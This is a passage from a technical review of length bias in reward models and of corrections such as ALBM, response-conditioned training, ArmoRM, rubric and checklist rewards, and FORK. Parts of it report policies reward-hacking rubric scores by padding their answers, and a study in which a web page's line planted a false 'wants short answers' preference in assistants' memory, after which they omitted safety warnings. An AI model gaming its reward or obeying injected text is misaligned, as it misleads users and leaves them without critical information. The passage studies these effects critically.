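That frequency can be estimated. If people chose the longer response in 55.7% of test pairs, the share that Singhal and colleagues found for WebGPT as a whole, the standard model picked the longer response in about 73% of pairs, ALBM in about 59%, and the other two in about 48%. So ALBM's overall tendency is close to people's, while the uniform corrections went somewhat too far. (ALBM's correlation with length is nonetheless the closest to zero, because the correlation pools responses to different prompts.)

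The average in the last column is a fairer comparison. A rule that picked the longer response at random in a fixed share of pairs would average exactly 50%, whatever the share, because each failure it avoided in one subset would add one in the other. ALBM's average is 3.3 points better than the standard model's and 2.3 better than the balanced model's. This suggests that ALBM learned something beyond a more moderate preference for length.

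It is less clear that the gain comes from the prompt analyser. ALBM differs from ODIN in that it keeps the length head, trains each head separately on the preferences, and computes w(x) from the prompt. Isolating the effect of the last difference would require replacing w(x) with the best single constant and retraining, but Bu and colleagues report no such run. A moderate constant weight would also fall between the standard model and ODIN on both failure rates, and it might account for a good part of the gain.

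The improvement in overall accuracy is also small, at just under one point. The paper doesn't report the size of the test set. If it has 2,000 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy figure would be about 1.1 points, though the standard error of the difference could be smaller because all the models score the same pairs.

The appendix includes further tests with two other base models and two other datasets, Stack and RM-static. RM-static is a set of multi-turn conversations taken from Anthropic's data.

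| Test | Standard | Balanced data | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| RM-static | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Stack | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

ALBM beats both uniform corrections in all five tests, usually by several points. It beats the uncorrected model in only two, and averages 62.7% accuracy across the five, compared with 62.8% for the uncorrected model. These results therefore support the criticism of uniform correction more strongly than the claim that a learned weight is better than no correction. However, ALBM's scores are much less correlated with length than the uncorrected model's. On Llama-3-8B, for example, the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

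Accuracy is a questionable measure here, because the test labels may contain the same bias towards length as the training labels. Supporters of removing length would say that a successful correction would produce a drop of three or four points. The figures don't distinguish this reading from that of Bu and colleagues, because ODIN would disagree with the raters more often under either one.

### After policy training

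A better test is whether the corrected reward produces better answers. Bu and colleagues trained a policy on each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a baseline policy trained on the standard reward model. The baseline's answers averaged 261 tokens. The last two columns show each policy's lead over the baseline, which is its share of wins minus its share of losses. One column covers prompts where WebGPT's raters had chosen the longer response, and the other covers prompts where they had chosen the shorter one.

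| Policy | Average length | Wins | Losses | Lead, longer chosen | Lead, shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 198 | 16% | 50% | −40 | −28 |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% | −36 | −4 |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% | −14 | +8 |
| ALBM | 228 | 37% | 28% | +10 | +8 |

ALBM is the only correction that came out ahead overall. Its answers were shorter than the standard policy's, so a bias toward length in GPT-4o can't explain the win. The subsets are more informative here than they were for the reward models, because the policies wrote new answers and the raters' earlier choice gives at least a hint about what kind of answer the prompt calls for. ODIN and ALBM have the same lead on prompts where raters had chosen the shorter response, but where raters had chosen the longer one, ODIN is 14 points behind and ALBM is 10 points ahead. We would expect this pattern if ODIN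 had given up useful length that ALBM kept.

However, the sample seems to have been small. Every percentage that Bu and colleagues give for the subsets is even, which suggests 50 prompts in each. If so, there were 100 comparisons in total, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 37 wins to 28 losses about three times in ten. The averages also omit the most relevant measurement, which is how answer length varies with the kind of question. If the prompt analyser works as intended, the policy should write longer answers to some kinds of question and shorter answers to others. An average of 228 tokens is compatible with this, but equally with answers that are all slightly shorter than before.

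### Four Reddit communities

Bu and colleagues come closest to testing the prompt's role directly in an experiment on SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit replies. They sampled posts from communities about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and edited the replies in opposite directions. In one version they lengthened the chosen reply and shortened the rejected one, and in the other they did the reverse. They call the result the Length Effect:

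Length Effect = |accuracy with chosen longer − accuracy with chosen shorter|

A reward model that ignored length would have a Length Effect of zero. In every community, the standard model had a high Length Effect and ODIN had a lower one. ALBM's Length Effect rose and fell across communities much as the correlation between human ratings and reply length did.

Length Effect is an absolute value, so it doesn't distinguish a preference for long replies from a preference for short ones. A reward model that got 80% right when the chosen reply was longer and 40% when it was shorter would have a Length Effect of 0.4, and so would one with those two accuracies swapped. For a claim about learning when to favour brevity, the sign matters most. The human correlations in the plot are also all positive, so no community in the test favoured shorter replies overall.

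There are only 24 ways to rank four communities, so a reward model whose Length Effect had nothing to do with human preferences would still match the human ranking by chance one time in 24. A community is also a much broader category than a type of request, since people ask for both facts and explanations in all four communities. Bu and colleagues don't describe how they lengthened the replies, which matters because added information and added filler should affect the score differently.

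They also acknowledge that, in preliminary experiments, some combinations of model and dataset showed no exploitation of length, and that they don't know which conditions cause such exploitation.

### One response, two prompts

The prompt analyser lets a reward model weight length according to the prompt, but the model still learns from pairs in which length and preference are only loosely connected. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) keep the architecture unchanged and build training pairs that a reward model can't rank correctly without using the prompt.

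They first checked how much standard reward models use the prompt. They trained six on OpenAssistant conversations, then replaced every test prompt with either the words "empty prompt" or a randomly chosen prompt from another conversation. Accuracy hardly changed. It ranged from 56% to 64% with the real prompts, 58% to 65% with the empty one, and 56% to 64% with random ones. The reward models also picked the same response as they had with the real prompt in at least 85% of pairs. This extends Xu and colleagues' finding about reward models for mathematics to models trained on human preferences. A reward model that keeps at least 85% of its choices under a random prompt can't be varying the weight of length much in response to that prompt.

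In a more direct test of the same reward models, Cai and colleagues put an explicit word limit in the prompt and offered two responses with the same meaning, only one of which kept to the limit. The models chose that response close to 50% of the time, so although they were sensitive to length, they couldn't reliably judge whether a response followed an instruction about it.

The obvious remedy is to add word limits to ordinary training pairs and mark the response that obeys the limit as the better one. Cai and colleagues tried several versions of this. The reward models learned to follow limits quickly, but they became worse than standard models at judging the content. Their alternative, which they call the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model, holds the response fixed and compares two prompts. From each original pair, with prompt x, chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, they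 make two new ones:

- They add to x a length limit that y_c breaks, which gives a new prompt x₁. The chosen response should score higher under x than under x₁.
- They add to x a length limit that y_r meets, which gives a new prompt x₂. The rejected response should score higher under x₂ than under x.

For example, suppose the chosen response has 200 words and the rejected one has 90. The 200-word response should then lose points when the prompt demands 150 words or fewer, and the 90-word response should gain points when the prompt demands 100 words or fewer. Some of the limits set a minimum instead of a maximum. The loss for the new pairs is

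−ln σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x₁, y_c)) − λ ln σ(r(x₂, y_r) − r(x, y_r))

where λ balances the two kinds of pair. Training uses the new pairs together with the original ones. As Cai and colleagues point out, building the new pairs takes no outside language model, and it needs no new human labels either, since a program can count words.

This design reverses which terms cancel in the earlier algebra. Each new pair has the same response on both sides, so any bonus that depends only on the response cancels. A fixed credit per token therefore can't help the reward model with the new pairs, and neither can a general bonus for bold text or a confident tone. To get the pairs right, the network has to relate the prompt to the response.

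A bonus for the prompt no longer cancels, so the network could still learn a shortcut. If training included only the pairs built from chosen responses, every length limit would be on the losing side, and the network could succeed by marking down any prompt that contained one. When Cai and colleagues left out the pairs built from rejected responses, the reward models did give responses lower scores when the prompt set a length limit, even if the responses kept to it. With either kind of pair missing, accuracy on word limits was only 33% to 46%. With both kinds present, a limit appears on the winning side as often as on the losing side, so reacting to the limit without comparing it with the response would not help.

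To measure how well the reward models judged content, Cai and colleagues built a test set on which a preference for longer responses doesn't improve accuracy. GPT-4o rewrote each pair twice without changing its meaning, making the preferred response shorter in one version and longer in the other. Across the six base models, accuracy on this set was 54% to 61% for standard reward models, 56% to 68% for ODIN, and 70% to 73% for the response-conditioned models. The gain over ODIN was at least 5.5 points on every base model. These differences are much larger than any that Bu and colleagues report, partly because the test set removes the advantage that a standard model gets from the raters' preference for longer responses.

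Policy training showed a similar but less impressive improvement. Cai and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on rewards from a 7-billion-parameter reward model and compared its answers with those it gave before training. The trained model won 40% of comparisons when it used the standard reward, 45% with ODIN, and 49% with the response-conditioned reward, and its average answer lengths were 597, 336 and 277 respectively. Even the best of the three therefore barely matched the model before training, unless many of the remaining comparisons were ties. They had more success with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the new pairs raised the win rate from 43% to 64% while the average length fell from 248 to 205.

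The main limitation for task types is that all the new pairs contain explicit length limits. Few people who ask where garlic gets its spice add "in 50 words or fewer". A reward model could learn to apply every such limit without learning that a factual question calls for a short answer. When Cai and colleagues scored versions of one response at three different lengths with no limit in the prompt, the response-conditioned model's scores varied less than those of any other model they tried. Their model is closer to having a neutral default with an exception for explicit instructions than to having a length weight that varies with the task.

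Stopping at explicit length limits may be sensible for some purposes. They are easy to check, so the objection that nobody can verify a learned exception doesn't apply. The method could in principle go further, since Cai and colleagues note that it suits other kinds of instruction. One could pair a response with two prompts that imply different lengths without stating them, such as a request for a definition and a request for a lesson. But then a person would have to judge which prompt the response suits better, and the method would lose the easily obtained labels that make it attractive.

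### Information as the reason for length

Both approaches so far treat length as the thing to weigh. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mostly because longer answers contain more information. They studied language models used as judges rather than trained reward models, so the results carry over only by analogy. They split the quality of a response into two parts that add together:

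quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

Their experiments use the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, and a version of GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. When they pasted the same answer three times in a row, which tripled the length and added no information, the judge preferred the original more than half the time. It also marked down answers full of broad, unrelated detail. When they asked for concise or detailed answers, with no other instruction about quality, the judge preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary answers to concise ones. The judge therefore penalised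 what this report calls verbosity and rewarded what it calls elaboration.

Hu and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asks for detailed, relevant and logical answers. With it, GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 70% on AlpacaEval, and three other models gained 20 to 23 points on average over six sets of instructions. The prompt raises both desirability and information, so we can't tell from these gains how much comes from the added detail.

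If this account also holds for reward models, a correction that removes everything correlated with length will also remove credit for information, which is a reason to expect the losses in accuracy that Bu and colleagues found. But the split gives information the same weight on every instruction, because more information is better when all 805 instructions are pooled. In one of the paper's examples, the instruction is to decide whether a tweet is offensive, which takes one word. GPT-4 preferred an answer several hundred words long, while people preferred a much shorter one. The weight on information therefore needs to depend on the prompt, just as the weight on length does.

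By contrast, *One Bias After Another* requires only that extra words never lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. It does not require neutrality about length in general. The researchers test this with mathematics questions, because a correct solution can be shortened or lengthened and remain correct. For each question, they produce a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer.

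The credit for correctness limits how large the weight on length can safely be. Suppose a reward model gives a correct answer 2 points more than an incorrect one, and length is worth 1.39 points per 100 tokens, as for explanations in the worked example. An incorrect answer then scores higher if it is at least 145 tokens longer. A learned weight can match people's preferences between two correct answers and still be too large when the credit for correctness is modest. Reducing the weight on length or increasing the one on correctness could fix this, and the reward model could still use what the prompt implies about length.

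### When a preference for brevity removes too much

A length weight learned from the prompt will sometimes be negative, and then the policy has to leave something out. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested what assistants drop when the user appears to want short answers. The study covers 100 everyday decisions in areas such as health, money and safety. Each comes with a few saved facts about the user and a question that doesn't mention the risk those facts create. For example, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain, and a good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide.

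The experiment changed only the assistant's stored memory of the user. In one condition, the line "Prefers short, simple answers" was added to the memory. In another, the assistant had earlier summarised a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants, and some models saved that line as the user's own wish for very short answers without warnings. Two language models graded the answers, and an item counted as missing only if both agreed it was absent. The table gives the share of answers that lacked at least one critical item.

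| Assistant | No stored preference | User prefers short answers | Preference planted by a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 5% |

With the user's stored preference for short answers, 78% to 96% of the answers with a gap gave no sign that anything was missing. The effect also occurred without memory: when the question itself included "Please keep it simple", 13% to 51% of answers had a gap, depending on the assistant. Some assistants also began to make choices for the user. On 20 questions that depend on personal priorities, such as which type of life insurance to buy, they almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off, but with the stored preference Gemini did so 38% of the time and DeepSeek 33%.

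Most of the loss came from shortening the answers. Cahyono estimates that memories about the user, such as a wish for brevity or a tendency to anxiety, made a gap 14 points more likely overall but only 3 points more likely among answers of equal length. Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 38 under the stated preference. But a short answer can still be adequate. In the generator example, the same Gemini model produced a 23-word answer that told the user to keep the machine at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors.

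The study tests finished assistants, so it can't show which rewards led to this behaviour. It also doesn't establish how much harm the behaviour causes. Language models wrote and checked the scenarios, and the only human reviewer was the author. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and stated a plan based on the answer, 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition, and missing warnings hardly increased the rate. A capable model may fill the gaps from its own knowledge in cases where human readers may not.

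Still, the result exposes a weakness in a score of the form r_Q + w(x) · r_L. The length term gives the same credit for cutting a warning as for cutting a pleasantry of equal length. Only the quality term can penalize the loss of the warning, and a reward model that has learned how short an answer should be may not have learned which facts it must contain. Cahyono tried separating the choice of facts from the choice of length. The assistant first listed up to three points that the user had to know, using the saved facts and the question but not the description of the user's preferences. It then wrote a simple answer that had to include those points. In tests that combined a memory of an anxious user who likes brevity with a request to keep things simple, this lowered the share of answers with gaps from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek and from 68% to 44% for Gemini. An instruction never to omit critical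 information lowered it only to 31% for DeepSeek and 58% for Gemini.

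## The case for scoring separate criteria chosen for each prompt

Cahyono's assistants left out fewer warnings when they listed what the user had to know before writing a short answer. To compute a reward, a judge can likewise first work out what the request needs, then score the response on each need separately. Supporters of this approach object to a single holistic score because it combines too many judgements. A preference label records which response won but not why, so a network trained on labels has to infer whether a long answer won for its accuracy, its detail or its length.

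To build such rewards, researchers have weighted attribute scores according to the prompt, used checklists written for individual prompts, and had language models write down principles before scoring. The question of how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk can illustrate each method. Its three candidate answers were "About ten minutes", a padded version of 22 words, and another 22-word version that also says to leave the egg in cold water for five minutes.

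### Attribute scores with weights from the prompt

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B that gives every response 19 scores and then combines them. The scores predict ratings from eight datasets on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Unlike preference pairs, these ratings show how much two responses differ.

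Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Verbosity here means the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for, and it includes useful elaboration as well as padding. Unlike a word count, the rating depends on the request, so the same 22 words could rate high for verbosity as an answer to "How long?" and low as a cooking lesson.

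ArmoRM combines its attribute scores using a gate, a small network that takes as input the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. The gate gives each attribute a non-negative weight, g_i(x), and the weights sum to 1. Wang and colleagues want safety to count heavily on prompts that could easily lead to unsafe answers, and much less on requests for help with maths. Bu and colleagues also compute a weight from the prompt, but only for length.

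Because no weight can be negative, the gate can't count any attribute against a response. Most of the attributes also rise with verbosity, so the total would favour long answers. ArmoRM therefore adjusts each attribute score r_i before the gate weights it:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity

R(x, y) = Σ g_i(x) · r_i′(x, y)

Wang and colleagues choose each λ_i so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback, a large set of rated responses. They then train the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

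The λ_i are the same for every prompt, but the total deduction for verbosity, Σ g_i(x) · λ_i, changes with the gate. In an invented example with two attributes, λ is 0.1 for correctness and 0.8 for depth. For the question "How long?", the gate puts 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on depth. For "Teach me to boil an egg", it puts 0.5 on each. The ratings are the same for both requests to keep the arithmetic simple.

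| Answer | Correctness | Depth | Verbosity | Score, "How long?" | Score, "Teach me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.53 | 2.05 |
| Padded | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.19 | 1.15 |
| With cold water | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.39 | 2.15 |

The three-word answer scores highest on the question and the cold-water answer scores highest on the lesson, while the padded answer scores lowest on both. Without the deduction, the cold-water answer would also score highest on the question, by 3.9 to 3.7. So this design can separate padding from elaboration and vary the value of elaboration by task, even with a fixed set of λ_i.

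It is less certain that ArmoRM learned to do this. On RewardBench, it was more accurate than the Bradley–Terry model it was built from on Chat Hard (76.8% vs. 65.1%), Safety (92.2% vs. 87.8%) and Reasoning (97.3% vs. 86.4%), but less accurate on the easier Chat category (96.9% vs. 99.4%). The comparison includes no version of ArmoRM with constant weights, so it doesn't isolate the gate's effect. The gain on Chat Hard is also weak evidence because the shorter response is usually correct there, so a uniform deduction for verbosity could produce the same gain.

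### A checklist for each prompt

ArmoRM has the same 19 attributes for every request and changes only their weights. A rubric can contain criteria that apply to one prompt alone. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A second language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

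(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

For the egg question, a sensible rubric might have an essential criterion, a correct time (1.0), and an important one, the absence of filler and unneeded advice (0.7). The three-word answer scores 1, and the other two score 1.0/1.7, or 0.59. For the lesson, the rubric might include a correct time (1.0), a way to cool the egg (0.7) and the absence of filler (0.7). The cold-water answer then scores 1, the three-word answer 0.71 and the padded one 0.42. The rankings fit what each request calls for, though no criterion mentions length.

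Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up the weights. This suggests that much of the rubric's value comes from telling the judge what to look for. Their most direct test of prompt-specific criteria compared them with a fixed list used for every prompt, which included a criterion that the response be concise. The fixed list did worse, and the researchers attribute this to the requirements and common failures that a generic list misses.

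In one test, they trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physicians' rubrics, and evaluated on 1,000 others. The score was 23.9% after training on a judge's plain rating, 31.7% after training on comparisons with a reference answer, and 35.9% after training on a rubric based on the reference answer. HealthBench also scores by rubric, which gives an advantage to policies that have learned to satisfy rubrics. The experiments cover only medicine and science, and the results don't separate short factual questions from requests for an explanation.

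*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of requests, using 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. To find the criteria, the researchers generated responses of varying quality to each instruction and asked a language model to list the ways a response could fail. The model turned these into yes/no questions and rated the importance of each from 0 to 100. A judge scored each response 25 times on each question, and the researchers averaged the scores. When a short program could check a requirement, such as whether a given word appeared, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score.

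Some of the resulting checklists do reflect the task. For a question about how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service, the list rewards covering several effects (importance 80), but also concision and the absence of irrelevant information (75 each). For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the only two items are that the text is in Spanish and that the translation is accurate and complete. Neither item rewards or penalises a longer answer.

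The researchers used the weighted scores to pick the better of two responses, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. On FollowBench, which sorts instructions by type of constraint, the share of responses meeting every constraint rose for all four types:

| Trained on choices from | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.0% | 87.3% | 78.1% | 60.0% |
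| Skywork reward model | 62.7% | 88.0% | 74.7% | 52.8% |
| ArmoRM | 62.0% | 89.3% | 71.8% | 58.4% |
| Checklists | 64.0% | 90.7% | 80.0% | 66.4% |

The checklists helped most with content constraints, which narrow the range of valid answers to an open question. On AlpacaEval's general requests, the Skywork reward model did better, raising the length-adjusted win rate from 36.2% to 41.5%, compared with 37.1% for checklists. The checklists' advantage is therefore clearest when the prompt states its requirements, but users who want a short answer often don't say so.

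The checklists had mixed results at predicting the better response on RewardBench. Their accuracy was a little above ArmoRM's on Chat Hard (80.7%), but well below it on Chat (90.0%), Reasoning (88.5%) and Safety (71.4%). These categories don't separate requests by how much detail they call for.

### Judges that write their own criteria

A generative reward model produces text before it gives a score, so it can write the criteria and apply them in one pass. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which generates a set of principles for the prompt, uses them to critique the responses and derives a score. It can repeat this process several times in parallel and decide the final reward by a vote. For the egg question, one set of principles might emphasise directness and another practical help. If most sets emphasised directness, the three-word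 answer would win the vote. Sampling more sets reduces the influence of any one unlucky set, but it won't correct a tendency they all share.

*RM-R1* (2025) presents reward models that first classify the prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat, the model writes a rubric, justifies it and evaluates the responses against it. For reasoning, it judges correctness first. The scoring therefore depends explicitly on the type of task, but two types are too few to determine how much length should count. "How long should I boil an egg?" and "Teach me to boil an egg" would probably both be classified as chat, so the rubric would have to capture the difference between them.

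More recent work uses human preferences to train the model that writes the rubrics. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the model writes several rubrics for a preference pair. Each rubric gets a reward of +1 if it ranks the two responses as people did and −1 if it doesn't. The shortest successful rubric gets 1.1 instead, provided that the successful rubrics average at least five criteria. This bonus keeps the rubric short but doesn't directly affect the response.

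This kind of training ties the criteria to what people chose, but if raters favour long answers for poor reasons, the model writing the criteria can earn reward with criteria that long answers happen to satisfy. A reader could at least see such criteria and object to them, which is much harder with a weight inside a network.

### Why longer answers satisfy more criteria

The main objection to rubrics is that most criteria reward a response for containing something. Adding a sentence can satisfy another criterion and rarely breaks one, so training a policy on the score encourages longer responses even if the judge has no bias toward length.

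In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria for 500 medical prompts from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics written by language models. Presence-based criteria, which reward facts, disclaimers or stylistic features, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

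They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rubric scores and compared its answers at eight points in training. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The satisfaction rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for presence-based criteria but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for absence-based criteria. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, showed the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

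Some prompts need longer answers than others, so the researchers subtracted each prompt's average before relating length to satisfaction. Within a prompt, the correlation between length and satisfaction was 0.525 for presence-based criteria and −0.005 for absence-based ones.

The longer answers were worse by other measures. A panel of three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when not given it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80 and factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00. Answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria made more false claims because they made more claims altogether, and the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria an answer satisfied.

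Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are correlations and don't prove that the imbalance caused the growth in length. They found weaker versions of the same patterns on HealthBench, which they consider consistent with its more balanced rubrics. But they tested the same trained policy there, so HealthBench's rubrics affected only the measurement. Training a policy on a more balanced rubric would be a better test.

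*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a judge with a rubric rewards answers for the criteria they cover, and that length is only a proxy for coverage. Within a question, longer answers did score higher with all six judges, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But when the study compared whole sets of answers, one model's answers averaged about 230 characters and another's about 520, and their mean scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868.

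This supports the judge more than it supports using the judge's scores as a training reward. If the answer that covers more criteria is usually longer, training for coverage will still lengthen answers. The models in that comparison had not been trained against the rubrics. The extra text may also lack the missing information. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls high scores "vacuous credit" when the information or action a criterion requires is absent from the response. This credit can persist after someone removes the relevant information.

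Rubrics don't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a health model trained on rubric-based rewards averaged 364 tokens per answer, compared with 683 for the original model and 425 for one trained on human-written rubrics. The effect on length must depend on the criteria, the starting model or the training method. *Health-SCORE* also cautions that shorter answers don't rule out other shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues describe bias substitution, in which removing one bias leads a policy to exploit another, and they apply this account to rubric scores as well.

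### Criteria that penalise excess

One remedy is to add criteria that long-winded answers fail. Viswanathan and colleagues did this after early versions of their policy began writing overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself. They added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum importance of 100, that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a tone that suits the context. Gunjal and colleagues wrote pitfalls into their rubrics, but the HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without them. They suspect that a language model can't easily anticipate the mistakes a policy will make.

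One criterion against excess may also not be enough, because once an answer has failed it, further sentences don't lower its score. Suppose the rubric for the egg question rewards a correct time (1.0), starting from boiling water (0.7), cooling the egg (0.7), a remark about egg size (0.3) and the absence of unneeded advice (0.7). The three-word answer scores 1.7/3.4, or 0.50. The cold-water answer fails the last criterion but still scores 0.71, and adding a sentence about egg size would raise its score to 0.79.

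Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested several versions of the reply, again by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub. One version added two criteria to every rubric, one against padding and tangents and one against factual errors. Another raised the weights of the absence-based criteria, an experiment that Mahmoud and colleagues had suggested. The researchers' own proposal, FORK, changes how the reward is calculated:

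1. A language model splits the response into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings and headings.
2. Each criterion has one point, which the units that help to satisfy it share equally. Repeating a fact therefore splits the credit.
3. A unit counts as necessary if its points reach a threshold that the judge sets for the response. The judge separately checks whether the unit is factually correct.
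4. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. Recall is the ordinary rubric score.
5. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall. With equal weights, it is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the egg rubric contained only the correct time, the three-word answer would have precision, recall and reward of 1. Adding three unnecessary sentences would lower precision to 0.25 and the reward to 0.40, and adding seven would lower the reward to 0.22. The ordinary rubric score would be 1 in all three cases. Unlike a yes/no criterion, precision lowers the reward further with each unnecessary sentence.

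The table gives average lengths in characters and how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained policy to the original model. Ryu and colleagues ran fewer of the comparisons in science.

| Reward | Length, medicine | Win rate, medicine | Length, science | Win rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2,432 | – | 2,673 | – |
| Ordinary rubric score | 9,195 | 3.1% | 4,453 | 38.6% |
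| Two general criteria added | 8,457 | 4.3% | 4,128 | 42.5% |
| Absence-based criteria weighted more | 9,106 | 8.5% | – | – |
| Judge's overall preference | 3,584 | 65.4% | – | – |
| FORK | 3,533 | 68.0% | 3,038 | 61.5% |

The added criteria shortened medical answers by only 8%, and heavier weights for absence-based criteria shortened them by 1%. FORK shortened them by 62% and kept most of the gain in coverage. Its recall was 32.5%, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary rubric score and 22.6% for the original model. A version of FORK that gave recall slightly more weight reached 35.8% recall. Penalising excess can therefore work, but the penalty has to increase as the excess does.

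The fifth row counts against the view that holistic judgement is the wrong way to score responses. The policy in that row was trained on a judge's single verdict about whether its response was better overall than the original model's. Its answers were about as short as FORK's and won nearly as often, though its recall was lower, at 27.5%. But the judge was told to consider rubric coverage, necessity and factual correctness, so its verdict was holistic only in that it combined these into one overall judgement.

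Language models judged all these comparisons, and the win rates change a great deal with the judge's instructions. One variant of FORK, which took its precision criteria from a comparison of two responses before training, produced medical answers averaging 6,748 characters. It won 20.7% of comparisons under the main judging prompt and 88.6% under another. FORK itself had a higher win rate than this variant under the main prompt but a lower one, 84.8%, under the other. Without human judgements, we can't tell which prompt better reflects how much length readers would accept.

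Precision also doesn't settle how much elaboration a request calls for, because FORK defines a necessary sentence as one that helps to satisfy the rubric. If the egg rubric includes cooling and egg size, sentences about them count as necessary even if the cook doesn't want them. One of Gunjal and colleagues' science rubrics has an optional criterion called "Enhanced Detail", which rewards additional examples. FORK would count those examples as necessary, just like the answer itself. The method can remove repetition and digressions, but it depends on the rubric writer knowing when a question needs only one fact. The tests in medicine and science don't measure how often rubric writers get this right.

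## Whether people's preference for length differs by task

A weight that changes with the prompt is only worth learning if people reward length more on some requests than on others. Rubrics depend on the same assumption, because their writers have to know which questions call for detail. In the worked example, people preferred longer explanations but shorter factual answers. Researchers can't tell from pooled win rates whether real preferences reverse like this. They need ratings of several responses to each prompt, so they can measure the value of length within each prompt and compare it across prompts.

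### Length and context in PRISM

PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, has ratings of this kind. Each participant had up to seven conversations with AI models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed these opening ratings, which 1,396 people living in 35 countries gave to 29,347 responses from 21 models.

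They fitted a regression of the form

rating = conversation baseline + Σ (weight × feature) + model + position + error

with twelve features computed from the text, including length, formatting and relevance to the prompt. Each conversation has its own baseline, so the weights reflect only comparisons that one person made between answers to one prompt. The model and position terms absorb the general popularity of a model and the order of the answers on the screen. Length enters as the logarithm of the word count, which means that going from 30 words to 60 counts as much as going from 100 to 200.

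With the other features held equal, a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, compared with a typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst ratings in a conversation. Length had the largest of the twelve weights, although PRISM's survey of what people want from AI did not include a question about it.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu then let the weights vary with prompt length and the kind of conversation. Some conversations were about the participant's values, some were about a controversial topic, and the rest were unguided, meaning the participant could raise anything. The table gives the average weight of each of five features and its shifts relative to an unguided conversation with a prompt of average length.

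| Feature | Average weight | Shift, values | Shift, controversial topic | Shift per standard deviation of prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | +0.96 | +1.68 | +1.38 |
| Relevance to prompt | 3.69 | −0.60 | −1.43 | −0.25 |
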